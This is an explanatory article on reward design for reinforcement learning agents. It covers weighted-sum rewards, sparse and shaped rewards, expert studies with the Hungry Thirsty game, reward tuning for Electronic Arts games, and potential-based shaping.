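# Automating reward design for reinforcement learning agents from natural-language instructions

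## What is a reward function, and how does it shape an agent's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Game developers have used reinforcement learning to test games, control computer opponents and generate content, and robotics researchers use it to train machines in simulation.

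The reward function is the agent's only source of information about what people want from it, so someone, usually a specialist, has to write it well. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving parts of this job to language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. They hope people can describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words and let the model work out the numbers.

### A car learning to lap a track

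The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. In a racing game, the agent is the program driving the car, and the environment includes the track, the car's physics and the clock. Time is divided into short steps, and at step t the agent receives the state, s_t, which might include the car's position, speed and heading. The agent then picks an action, a_t, such as steering left while accelerating. The game computes where the car goes next, and the reward function maps the state and action to a number, r_t.

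A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is now usually a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from its start until something ends it. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) trained cars in a racing game at the games company Electronic Arts. Each episode ended when the car completed a lap, left the road or ran out of time.

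Training aims at the total reward over an episode, which is called the return. Most systems shrink later rewards before adding them up, multiplying by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of waiting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a single prize of 1 with a discount factor γ of 0.99. An agent that reaches the prize in 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, slightly more than the 0.84 it would get by taking 17 steps, so it has a small incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. As a rough guide, Murphy sets γ to 1 − 1/T for an agent that is expected to run for about T steps, so 0.99, the value in the Electronic Arts game, corresponds to a horizon of around 100 steps.

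Chance plays a part in most environments, so training aims to maximise the average, or expected, return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, treat a reward function as a way of ranking policies by expected return. The designer, the person who knows what behaviour is wanted, also has a ranking in mind, and the two can differ. Suppose a car earns +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of +3, while staying parked has a return of 0. Most people would prefer the car to stay parked, but training on this reward favours the drive that ends in a crash.

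### The reward as a weighted sum

A racing car has to do several things at once, and the usual way to fit them into one number is to measure each separately and add up the results. Afonso and colleagues write the reward at step t as

r_t = Σ_k w_k f_k(s_t, a_t)

Each f_k is a feature, a measured aspect of the behaviour that the game computes from the state s_t and the action a_t. Each w_k is a weight that multiplies the feature f_k and sets how much it counts. The sign Σ_k means that these products are added together for all features k.

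The car's reward function has four features. The speed feature rewards driving above a threshold and accelerating, and penalises driving very slowly or slowing down. The off-road feature detects when the car has left the track. Lateral position measures how far the car is to the left or right of the road's centre line. Alignment compares the car's heading with the direction of the next point on the track, and gives the most reward when the angle between them is small, for instance under ten degrees.

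Here is one step worked by hand, with invented values. The car is going fast into a bend, a little off the ideal line, with all its wheels on the road.

| Feature | Value f_k | Weight w_k | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Leaving the road | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Lateral position | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward r_t | | | 1.4 |

Had the car run wide on that step, the off-road feature would have been 1 instead of 0, and the reward 1.4 − 5 = −3.6. (All four weights are plain multipliers in this example. In the Electronic Arts game the lateral weight also picks the lane: a value of −0.5 teaches the car to drive down the centre of the left one.)

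Over 100 steps, without the discount, a fast driver earns 1.4 per step but cuts corners and runs off the road on four steps, for a total of 140 − 20 = 120. A careful driver never leaves the road, but its speed value of only 0.6 reduces its reward to 1.1 per step, for a lower total of 110. Doubling the off-road weight to −10 cuts the fast driver's total to 140 − 40 = 100 and leaves the careful driver's at 110, so careful driving now earns more.

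The ranking flips at a weight of −7.5, where the penalty for four trips off the road cancels the 30 points gained from extra speed. The fast driver still scores higher when the weight moves from −5 to −7, but not when it moves from −7 to −8. Behaviour therefore need not change in proportion to the weights, and a designer who changes a weight slightly and sees no effect has learned little about what the next change will do.

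Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which policy is best. Knox points out that rescaling the whole reward function leaves the best policies unchanged, so doubling all four weights would have made no difference. However, the weight a feature needs depends heavily on its units. One of the published driving rewards that Knox collects, for the simulator CARLA, gives 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. Had its developers measured speed in metres per second, the same incentive would have needed a weight of 0.18. Readers therefore can't judge a feature's importance from its weight without knowing how the feature behaves.

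### Sparse, dense and shaped reward

The most direct reward for a racing car would be 1 for finishing a lap and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of possible moves from one state to another that earn a reward above the base amount, and calls a reward sparse when that share is far below 1, without setting an exact threshold. A dense reward, such as the four-feature sum above, gives the agent feedback at nearly every step.

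Sparse rewards match the goal closely, but an agent can learn from one only if it sometimes succeeds by chance. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example from outside driving, in which video-generating models were trained on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, where the model already succeeded 66.1% of the time, success rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, it started at 2.4% and finished at 2.5%. Almost none of the model's attempts at FlowFree succeeded, so it could not learn from the rewards which attempts were better.

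An untrained car is in the second situation, since random steering will almost never carry it round a whole circuit. Discounting adds to the problem by shrinking a reward given at the finish. Successful laps in the Electronic Arts game took roughly 850 simulation steps, so if the discount of 0.99 applies at each step, the reward's value at the start of the lap is about 0.0002 of its undiscounted value.

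Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal the agent would rarely reach by luck. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested the effect in a grid world, a small game on a board of squares, in which agents have to block laser beams for one another to reach the exits. Crossing a laser was necessary but earned no reward. When the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, the agents learned a good policy much faster. The researchers then delayed this reward by one to four steps and found that the sooner it followed the crossing, the better the policy.

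More reward does not guarantee an easier task, and its placement seems to matter more than its quantity. In a separate test, the same two researchers removed unrewarded moves from a small map, which raised the reward density, and an agent exploring at random then reached the goal less often.

Shaping can also change the task. Knox shows this with an agent that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 for every move until it arrives works, because the return is then the negative of the travel time. If the reward is instead +1 for every move towards the goal, intended as a hint, the return counts those moves. Without discounting, an agent that steps away and back forever then collects more than one that arrives. Potential-based shaping, a restricted method, adds rewards in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but it requires knowledge of the task that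 designers may not have.

According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems in practice have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in. The Electronic Arts car is an example. None of its four features rewards finishing a lap, and two of them, alignment and lateral position, guide how the car drives. After training, the researchers count completed laps as a fitness metric, which is separate from the reward and measures how well the policy did the task.

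### Training runs and seeds

A training run begins with a policy network whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are random, so the car drives badly at first. The training algorithm identifies which actions led to higher returns than expected and adjusts the parameters to make those actions more likely. The car then drives again, and the process repeats until the returns stop improving. Afonso and colleagues used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a buffer of 20,480 steps of experience. They then ran the trained policy for 50 test episodes. A rollout is a recorded run of a trained policy, stored as numbers, text or video.

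The finished policy holds no copy of the reward function. The weights w_k influenced which parameters were kept during training, so editing them afterwards does not change how the car drives. Rescoring an existing policy under new weights, however, takes little computation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature totals that the policy is expected to accumulate. The comparison of the two drivers used this result to show that the corner-cutter earns less under the new weights. But the corner-cutter still cuts corners, and the best driving under the new weights may be a style that neither driver has shown. Finding it normally means training again.

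Conventional training fits a policy to one fixed reward and, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), traditionally assumes an agent with no prior knowledge of the environment or the task. The zero-shot methods that Di Ventura and colleagues classify instead learn in advance without a particular task, then extract a policy for any reward they are given, though only from behaviour that the earlier learning covers. In *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, Vora and Zhang (2025) use policies learned under old rewards to rule out some actions before training on a new reward. They describe learning from scratch as possible but often inefficient.

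Training once is not enough to judge a reward, because the result also depends on the agent's random starting parameters and the random choices it makes while exploring. A number called the seed determines both. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed ended in identical policies with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

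Scores on other tasks vary far more between runs. For *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of eight simulated control tasks, researchers trained every method with 20 seeds and measured how much additional runs reduced uncertainty about the average score. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it little. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, which made the result look more certain than it was.

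An average success rate can hide large differences between seeds. In Afonso and colleagues' experiments, which used five seeds, successful laps fell from 93.6% to 26% when a human expert doubled the car's off-road weight from −50 to −100. That 26% is a mean of 13 laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68 across the seeds. Only one set of five results fits both numbers: 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the seeds varied the training or only the test laps, but a split this extreme is hard to explain unless the policies themselves differed.

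### What a language model can supply

A language model can propose weights for existing features or write the whole reward function as code. It can also compare rollouts and choose the one closer to what the designer asked for.

Afonso and colleagues start from two difficulties that make such help attractive to game studios. First, finding the weights takes repeated trial and error by a reinforcement learning expert, working with a designer who knows how the car should drive but not which numbers will make it drive that way. Second, when the studio adds a track or alters the physics, weights that used to produce the right behaviour no longer do. Replacing these stale weights takes another round of proposals, each with its own training runs.

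## Why does designing a reward take an expert, and how well do experts do it?

The repeated trial and error that Afonso and colleagues describe is normal practice. Experts write a reward, train an agent and change the reward if the agent behaves wrongly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

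Designing a reward requires some knowledge of how a training algorithm adds up and discounts rewards, so it usually falls to specialists, but they make basic mistakes too. Knox and his colleagues examined published rewards for autonomous driving. Seven of the nine they could check gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked, the same flaw as in the earlier parked-car example. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox's group had used trial and error.

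### An hour with the Hungry Thirsty game

To watch the process directly, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people one hour to train an agent for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. The game lasts 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

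The fitness metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and then goes back for water.

The reward consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in:

- a: hungry and thirsty
- b: hungry but not thirsty
- c: fed but thirsty
- d: fed and not thirsty

This reward is a weighted sum of four features, exactly one of which equals 1 at any step. Copying the fitness metric gives the weights [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every algorithm available to the participants could learn from that reward, so they could have used it unchanged.

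All 30 participants had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents while thinking aloud, and submitted their best combination. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants used a six-by-six board and struggled, so the researchers cut it to four by four for the other 18.

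A trained agent can fail because of bad luck in training, so the researchers tested the submitted rewards separately. They used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the game, to find one policy for the participant's reward and another for [0, 0, 1, 1]. If the two policies kept the agent fed equally well over 100 test episodes, they counted the participant's reward as valid for that placement of food and water.

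Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. At that distance, the larger board was harder, with 4 of 12 rewards valid compared with 10 of 18 on the smaller board. Some participants may never have seen their reward fail, because the program chose the food and water positions again for each new agent and participants tried only about four different rewards on average.

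Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, adding hints that the task did not need. Most of the invalid rewards seem to have come from how people chose the values of these hints.

### Judging states one at a time

Most participants (83%) set the four numbers by judging how good each condition was. Participant P25, for example, judged being fed and not thirsty to be best and gave it 1, and judged being hungry and thirsty to be worst and gave it −1. P25 thought thirst was worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty.

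The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of conditions sounds sensible. An agent that does this is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 at every step. The alternative is a trip to the food, which is at most nine steps away on the small board. Once the agent starts eating, it gets about ten meals on average before it becomes thirsty. The table totals the rewards for such a trip without discounting.

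| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, fed and not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Last meal, when thirst strikes | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. The trip in the table is also lucky, because the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the same trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

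Replacing the 0.3 with 0 would not have fixed the reward. The trip would then earn −0.35 and drinking would earn 0, because the penalty for walking back thirsty cancels the reward for eating. Participant P5 noticed this problem in an earlier attempt and realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, since the agent cannot avoid it on the way back to the water.

Distance matters because it determines how often the agent incurs that penalty. If the food is three steps away, a successful trip takes 17 steps and earns 6.85 under P25's reward, compared with 5.1 for drinking, although about a quarter of such trips fail. Changing only the layout can therefore change which behaviour earns more under the same four numbers.

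One of the best rewards known for the game would look wrong to anyone who judged each condition separately. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] performed best in a version of the game without a time limit, even though it gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. It still works on the nine-step trip, which yields 4.95, while drinking yields −0.29.

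Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up over time, and those who knew about the problem did not always avoid it. Participant P23 warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, especially alongside a negative one for being hungry and thirsty, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], had this combination. It was valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

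### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A valid reward can still be hard to learn from, and how hard depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does well with the algorithm and settings its author used but another reward does better across a wider range of them. They trained new agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms (PPO, DDQN and A2C). They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

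That threshold is low, since 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes averages only four steps per 200-step episode. Some participants easily exceeded it. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for about one step in every five episodes. The submitted numbers are roughly a hundred times larger, and Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards can keep some algorithms from settling on a policy.

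They also ran a much larger test without participants. They tried every combination of nine values from −1 to 1 for the four numbers, except those that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, ten times on each and ranked the rewards by how long the agent stayed fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

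They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 and 0.12 for the other two pairs of discount factors. For two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the agent's estimates, it was 0.11. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means the rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, so the reward that worked better at one discount factor also worked better at the other only slightly more often than it would by chance.

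To compare algorithms, the researchers used 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in easy layouts. Across pairs of PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. It was highest for PPO and A2C, which had the same best reward, the plain [0, 0, 1, 1]. In each of the other five pairs, the two algorithms had different best rewards.

These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. As Knox points out, changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some of the change in rankings reflects a different task. At a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers also tested, a meal nine steps away counts for 0.2% of its value. Ten training runs per reward also leave some noise in each ranking, which pulls tau towards zero.

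The largest differences persisted when the researchers repeated the experiments with many more runs. Over 1,000 runs, agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] stayed fed for an average of 5,000 to 20,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Anyone who changes the algorithm or its settings should therefore check the reward again, even if the task is the same.

### Later tests with practitioners

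Booth and colleagues studied one toy game, and 29 of their 30 participants were students. People with years of practice might do better, although most real tasks require tuning more than four numbers. Two later studies, each with 11 practitioners, give some idea of how well the result generalizes.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used Hungry Thirsty again but set an easier task. Participants saw two rewards, mostly taken from the earlier study's data, and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts. Shown only the rewards and the rollouts, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Three people got every choice right, so the task can be done. One participant wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the outcome.

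The researchers then added a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which uses Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking of rollouts by return matches the expert's ranking. When participants could see the score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The expert's ranking in this study came from the game's own fitness metric, which is less noisy than the judgement of a person who is unsure or inconsistent.

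The second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task and had participants set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its reward has eight features, whose usual weights differ greatly in size. All 11 participants had a master's degree or doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing in each pair, then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

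After every change, all participants saw the return that the new weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the alignment coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the six who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 points, which with five people implies that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

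These groups are very small, and the participants could not train an agent between adjustments, which they would normally do. But the five people without the coefficient had the same clips and returns as the others, and they changed the weights 50 times on average, compared with 44 for the group that did better. Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of how one change of weights affects many comparisons at once.

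### Who does the work in a game studio

In these studies, the person writing the reward had a clear fitness metric or a set of marked examples. A game studio often starts instead with a description such as "a goalkeeper who plays like a professional", and the person who can judge the result usually doesn't write the reward.

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020), three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 people who build computer-controlled characters. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. A designer at a large studio, whose characters ran on hand-written rules, could rearrange existing blocks of behaviour but had to ask an engineer to write a new block or make a setting adjustable. An engineer at an independent studio found it a serious challenge to improve something as qualitative as behaviour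 by tuning numbers in code. Neither was using reinforcement learning, so the gap between describing a behaviour and producing it is not unique to reward design.

With reinforcement learning, closing the same gap takes longer. A designer at one of the labs described setting a goal for the agent, training it, judging what it did and adjusting parameters for the next run. Each round took days, and the lab could run only one at a time, which limited how many ideas the designer could try. Graphs of the return helped little unless the reward exactly matched the desired outcome, because an agent can earn a high return through a loophole. Only two of the 17 interviewees were designers, and the researchers found participants through referrals, so the interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

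More recent evidence comes mainly from Electronic Arts. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, trained agents to fly helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* so that testers could check whether players could reach every part of the map. They rewarded the agent for staying near the line between waypoints, facing the next waypoint, getting closer to it and reaching it, with an adjustable weight for each. They also penalized flying sideways or upside down.

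A designer could have listed most of those aims in plain words, but it is harder to know that every reward must correspond to something the agent can observe. If a helicopter agent is penalized for hitting the ground but cannot observe its height, the penalty looks random and undoes what the agent has learned. Gillberg and colleagues conclude that most game developers lack the expertise to write good rewards for specific testing behaviours. Making the system available to testers took extensive collaboration between researchers, testers and the game teams.

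For the goalkeeper in *EA SPORTS FC 25*, Electronic Arts went further in seeking outside expertise. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team asked a professional goalkeeper which situations keepers practise and how a real one would act in each. The engineers used the situations as training scenarios and, after extensive experimentation, turned the answers into a reward. The reward encourages saves and staying near the middle line, and penalises jittery movement. They included the last two parts because human players save energy, whereas an agent that never tires can make extra saves by moving constantly.

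Testers and professional players then looked for situations the trained agent handled badly, and the engineers trained it further on those situations without rewriting the reward. The agent's success rate in one situation rose from 28.4% to 77.6%, then fell to 69.0% as the team corrected two others. Before these corrections, the agent had saved 73.5% of shots in a separate test, compared with 65.6% for the game's hand-coded goalkeeper. Dividing the work this way was successful, but it took a research team to translate between the expert goalkeeper and the training algorithm.

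The same group is more optimistic about what experts could do themselves. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) argue that professional goalkeepers and other experts who are not skilled programmers can define a reward, because a reward describes behaviour at a higher level than code does. Changing hand-written rules can require a deep understanding of the existing system and may break it, while changing a reward means editing it and training again. This is a fair argument that rewards are easier to work with than large sets of rules, but it is weaker evidence that experts can write rewards alone, since in the group's own project the goalkeeper described the behaviour and engineers found the reward function.

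Elsewhere in the paper, they say that translating qualitative goals into a reward is "often difficult and unintuitive". They want designers to be the main users of such systems, but know of no existing tool that lets designers shape how characters behave in a finished game. They also consider it an open question whether designers should guide training by demonstrating the behaviour, comparing rollouts or shaping the reward.

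## Why do tuned weights stop working when the game changes?

Experts tune weights by watching how agents behave in one version of a game. Whether a weight gives the right behaviour depends on details of that version, such as how fast cars go and how often they crash. When a studio changes those details, the same weight can favour different driving.

### One weight in three versions of a game

Suppose a designer wants an agent to drive carefully in a racing game that puts the car back on the track whenever it falls off. Each episode is one lap with a time limit. The car earns speed points at the finish line and loses 60 points for each fall. A careful driver gets 90 speed points and falls 0.02 times per lap on average, a fast driver gets 100 and falls 0.2 times, and a parked car gets 0.

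The studio then tries two updates separately. One adds a speed boost, which gives the careful driver 10 extra speed points and the fast one 30. The other adds a narrow bridge, which raises the careful driver's falls to 1.6 per lap and the fast driver's to 3.

| Version | Careful | Fast | Parked | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 − 0.02 × 60 = 88.8 | 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 88 | 0 | Careful |
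| Speed boost | 100 − 0.02 × 60 = 98.8 | 130 − 0.2 × 60 = 118 | 0 | Fast |
| Narrow bridge | 90 − 1.6 × 60 = −6 | 100 − 3 × 60 = −80 | 0 | Parked |

A weight of 60 produces careful driving when the agent trains on the original game, but it no longer works after either change. Training with the boost produces reckless driving, and training with the bridge produces a car that stays at the start. The studio may not notice until it retrains, because the old policy does not become reckless by itself.

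The two updates require opposite changes to the fall penalty, p. In the original game, careful driving beats fast driving when 90 − 0.02p is greater than 100 − 0.2p, so p must exceed 55.6. The boost raises that threshold to 166.7. On the bridge, p must be below 56.25, or parking becomes the best option.

No single penalty alone works on both the boosted track and the bridge track. A bonus of 200 for finishing a lap and a penalty of 170 make careful driving best in all three versions. The bonus keeps the careful driver ahead of the parked car even on the bridge, where the careful driver's return is 90 + 200 − 1.6 × 170 = 18. Both drivers receive the bonus, so it does not change the gap between them.

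The same weakness appeared in Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty game, where many rewards that worked with the food near the water failed when the two were far apart.

### How often studios change their games

Games in development at Electronic Arts can change daily, and Sestini and colleagues expect some updates to require retraining an agent from scratch. They cut a full training run for their football goalkeeper from four days to about 12 hours, so that a developer could start it in the evening and have a new agent the next day. Training soldiers to move around in *Battlefield 6* takes about two hours. Each of these times is for one run, and tuning weights takes several runs.

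The helicopters' flight settings in *Battlefield 2042* also kept changing during development, and the developers lacked the time to rewrite the hand-coded controls to match. Gillberg and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model trained early in development will need retraining. That can mean retuning the reward or just confirming that the training setup still works. They advise studios to start from a stable copy of the game and accept updates only once training succeeds.

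Games keep changing after release. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which 80% of 50 popular games had received urgent updates. None of these sources reports how many updates made a reward outdated, and many updates probably don't have that effect.

### Four causes and a test

An agent can misbehave after an update for four different reasons, and retuning the weights fixes only one of them.

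**The weights favour another behaviour.** The existing features still measure what matters, but the balance between them is wrong, as in the boost and bridge examples.

**The reward has no feature for the new content.** Suppose spectators now stand on part of the road. A lap that hits them can have the same speed points and falls as a lap that steers round them, so both earn the same return whatever the weights are. Gillberg and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they used largely the same reward for helicopters and for zero-gravity flight in *Dead Space*. The helicopters needed an extra penalty term for flying sideways or upside down, because gravity makes those positions dangerous.

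**The reward no longer guides learning.** Suppose the studio adds a series of difficult jumps. A careful lap may still have the highest return, but an untrained car will almost never reach the finish line, where it gets its speed points.

**Only the policy is out of date.** Gillberg and colleagues first trained helicopter agents in a simple prototype whose thrust and turning radius differed from the real game's. The agents could learn the differences when they moved to the full game.

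To tell these causes apart, the designer needs recorded laps that show the desired driving in the new version, for example from a human driver.

1. Retrain with the old reward, using several seeds. If the agent now drives well, only the policy was out of date.
2. If it still drives badly, score its laps and the wanted laps with the old reward. If the wanted laps have the higher return, the reward ranks the two correctly but training did not find the better one. The agent needs more guidance, or simply more training.
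3. If the wanted laps do not score higher, total each feature separately and look for weights that would put them ahead. If such weights exist, retune. If none do, add a feature.

On the bridge, careful laps score −6 and parking scores 0, so the designer reaches step 3. With a penalty of 30, careful driving scores 42, fast driving 10 and parking 0, so retuning is enough. If the designer also includes laps from the boosted track, no single penalty puts careful driving ahead on both tracks, so the reward needs another feature, such as the finishing bonus.

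Step 3 requires no training, because the return is a weighted sum of the feature totals. But the new weights may favour behaviour that nobody has recorded, so the designer still has to retrain and check. Rare events also take many laps to measure, since a driver who falls 0.02 times per lap has about a 36% chance of completing 50 laps without falling.

A failure at step 2 can also come from what the agent observes. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had a language model search for rewards while agents received raw simulator data. With the best reward, agents reached 19% success on a grid-world task of placing one object beside another, and 1% on a task spanning several rooms. When the model could also rewrite the observations, success rose to 99% and 85%.

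### Potential-based shaping

If the reward has stopped guiding the agent, the obvious repair is to add hints, but hints can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the share of the lap completed. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the extra reward

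F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns a reward and losing ground costs one.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include an example that shows why penalising movement away from the goal matters. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the extra rewards around a full circle add up to zero.

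The general proof works by cancelling terms. For an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the extra rewards add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). They cancel, as do the terms for s₂ and every later state except the last. This leaves

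γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential at the end of an episode to 0, the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀), where G is the original return and Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The policy does not choose the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

The proof doesn't depend on the game's physics. Different physics would lead the car through different states, but the middle terms cancel for any sequence of states. So the guarantee holds after every update, as long as the program calculates F from the state the car actually reaches and sets the final potential to 0. If the final potential weren't 0, a car that parked halfway round could keep a reward for its progress.

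The same proof shows that potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best. If the potential is 0 at the start line, careful driving with the boost still earns 98.8 and fast driving still earns 118, so the reckless policy remains the best and the agent may just learn it sooner. Shaping also cannot make up for a missing feature, because policies with equal returns still have equal returns after it is applied.

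Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning. A potential based on straight-line distance can lead an agent into a dead end after the studio moves a wall. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent has to find it despite misleading shaping rewards. As Klassen explains, the ideal potential of a state is the best return obtainable from it, and a change in the game can alter that return. In one grid world, each move carries a penalty of 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If an update made moves less reliable, this estimate would be too optimistic.

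*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. But they were much less sensitive to changes in scale, which makes their weights easier to tune.

### Reusing a reward in a changed environment

Shaping can also be hidden inside a reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studies rewards that a program infers from demonstrations. Such a reward may favour turning left at some point because turning left used to lead to the goal. If the designer then moves a wall, the reward still favours the left turn. In effect, it contains a shaping term calculated from the state that the left turn used to reach, so the terms in the proof no longer cancel.

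Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze where agents had to go left around a wall during training and right around it afterwards. Rewards that depended on both state and action sent newly trained agents along the old, blocked route. When the researchers used their own method with a reward that depended only on the state, agents consistently reached the goal.

In another test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The intact robot's policy scored −58.8 on the damaged robot without retraining. Retraining raised the score to 130.3 with the learned state-only reward and to 315.5 with the true reward, so most of the remaining shortfall came from the learned reward and not from the harder task.

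Fu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a state-only reward gives the right policy under any dynamics. One condition is that the learned reward must reproduce how much worse each alternative action is, as well as which action is best. The racing reward depends only on finishing speed and falls, but its failure under new dynamics doesn't contradict the theorem. A designer who checks only that the car drives carefully hasn't shown that the reward meets this condition.

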